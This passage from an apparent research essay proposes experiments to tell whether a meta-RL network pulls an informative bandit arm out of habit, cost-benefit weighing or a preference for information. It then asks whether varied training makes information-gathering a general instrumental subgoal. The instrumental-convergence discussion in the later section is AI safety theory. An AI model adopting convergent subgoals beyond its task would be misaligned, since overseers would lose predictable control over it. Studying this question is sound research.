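A network that weighs the value of the information against the reward it gives up should pull the informative arm after one, two or three wrong guesses, but pull an untried candidate after four. A network that has only learned to open with arm 11 would not be expected to pull it later in the episode. A network that seeks information regardless of its use should pull the informative arm even on the last pull, when the information is useless.

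Success on this test would be strong evidence, because the fully trained network no longer encounters such situations in its own play. Failure would be weaker evidence, because later training may have overwritten whatever the network learned from these situations early on, when it chose almost at random.

### What each explanation predicts

The remaining tests need new training. The table compares three explanations of the first pull: a fixed habit, a trade-off between the reward given up and the reward gained later, and a preference for information itself. In the rows marked "varied", a network trains on many versions of the task and is then tested on new ones with its weights frozen.

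| Test | Training | Habit | Weighing | Liking for information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pull left, with the number of pulls shown at the start | Varied | Informative arm | A candidate | Informative arm |
| Target shown at the start | Varied | Informative arm | The target | The target |
| Payout scrambled | New network | Informative arm, if something other than information caused the habit | A candidate | A candidate |
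| Informative arm moved, with its new position shown | Varied | The arm in the old position | Informative arm | Informative arm |
| Cost raised past break-even, with the payouts shown | Varied | Informative arm | The better-paying alternative | Informative arm |

Scrambling the informative arm's reward is also useful with the frozen network, because it tests directly whether that reward controls the second pull. If the arm returns 0.2 when the target is arm 7, the network should go to arm 2. The test can't show why the network pulls the informative arm first, since that pull should stay the same whether it is a habit or the network is weighing the information against the reward it gives up.

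For the retrained version, the experimenter should start from new weights and repeat the whole entropy schedule. A trained network pulls arm 11 in every episode, and with the entropy weight at zero it may never try anything else. It would then earn about 8.55 per episode by searching after the wasted pull, compared with 11.0 for searching from the start. The experimenter could mistake the continued pulls of arm 11 for a preference for information, when the network had only stopped exploring.

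Moving the informative arm rules out a habit tied to one position, but a network could still learn to pull whichever arm the extra input marks, which would also be a habit. A better test is to use a safe arm to increase the reward the agent gives up when it pulls the informative arm, as long as the network has access to the safe arm's reward and the number of pulls in the episode. If the network trained on episodes of two, three, five and six pulls, then in an episode of four it would have to find a break-even point it had never been trained on.

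The informative arm is the better first choice only while the safe arm's reward is below a certain limit, which the experimenter has to calculate with the discount factor used in training. Over five pulls, the limit is 4.11 without discounting and 3.68 with the factor of 0.8 that Wang and colleagues used. A network trained with that factor should therefore prefer a safe arm that gives a reward of 4. An experimenter who compared undiscounted totals would mistake this preference for a failure to give up immediate reward for information.

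### Does training on many tasks make information-gathering a general subgoal?

In AI safety, instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to adopt some of the same subgoals, because these help with almost any goal. Gathering information is a likely example. If the idea holds for trained networks, an agent trained on enough different tasks would look for useful information in a new task even though nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

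Rentschler and Roberts propose that an agent trained only to maximize reward will learn to explore if its environment has recurring structure, if it can remember earlier events, and if training gives early actions credit for later rewards. What the agent discovers then stays useful long enough to raise its reward, so training reinforces exploration without a separate curiosity bonus. Their bandit results fit the first two conditions.

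Rentschler and Roberts's bandits have no arm that is worth pulling only for information, so a 2016 result from Wang and colleagues strengthens this argument. They showed that ordinary reward training can reinforce pulling such an arm, even at an immediate loss, when the later gain is large enough. An agent therefore does not need a built-in desire for information to accept a loss for it.

There is much less evidence that the network learned a general subgoal of seeking information, beyond this one task. The 2016 network trained on one family of bandits, with one source of information that was always in the same place and always worth using. Training could have reinforced pulling that arm without producing any wider tendency to look for information. Wang and colleagues mention earlier work in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes learned to approximate a planning algorithm, and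 they suggest that more varied training may lead to more explicit planning. This makes a general tendency more plausible, but the maze experiments did not test whether a network would give up reward for information.

Three further findings count against the argument. First, the bandit agent that Rentschler and Roberts trained did not need credit for later rewards, their third condition, to explore.

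Training can also teach an agent to avoid information, as Norman and Clune's experiments with the safe-arm bandit and treasure rooms show. In a third task, a maze, RL-squared scored 0 in every run. An agent trained on many tasks where getting information requires giving up reward might therefore learn a general habit of avoiding information.

Lange and Sprekeler's networks learned not to explore when exploring was not worthwhile. If training works well, it should produce an agent that gathers information when the expected gain exceeds the reward given up, a narrower tendency than seeking information in general. How often such an agent sought information would depend on how often its tasks made that worthwhile.

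A direct test would train the network on several kinds of information source. Some tasks could have an informative arm, others a map that takes time to read, and others a question that reduces the reward when asked. The experimenter would then freeze the network and give it a task with an unfamiliar kind of source, along with enough cues to recognize what the source offers. In half of the test episodes, the information should be worth less than the reward or time given up to get it, so that a network that always sought information would score no better on its first choice than one that never did.
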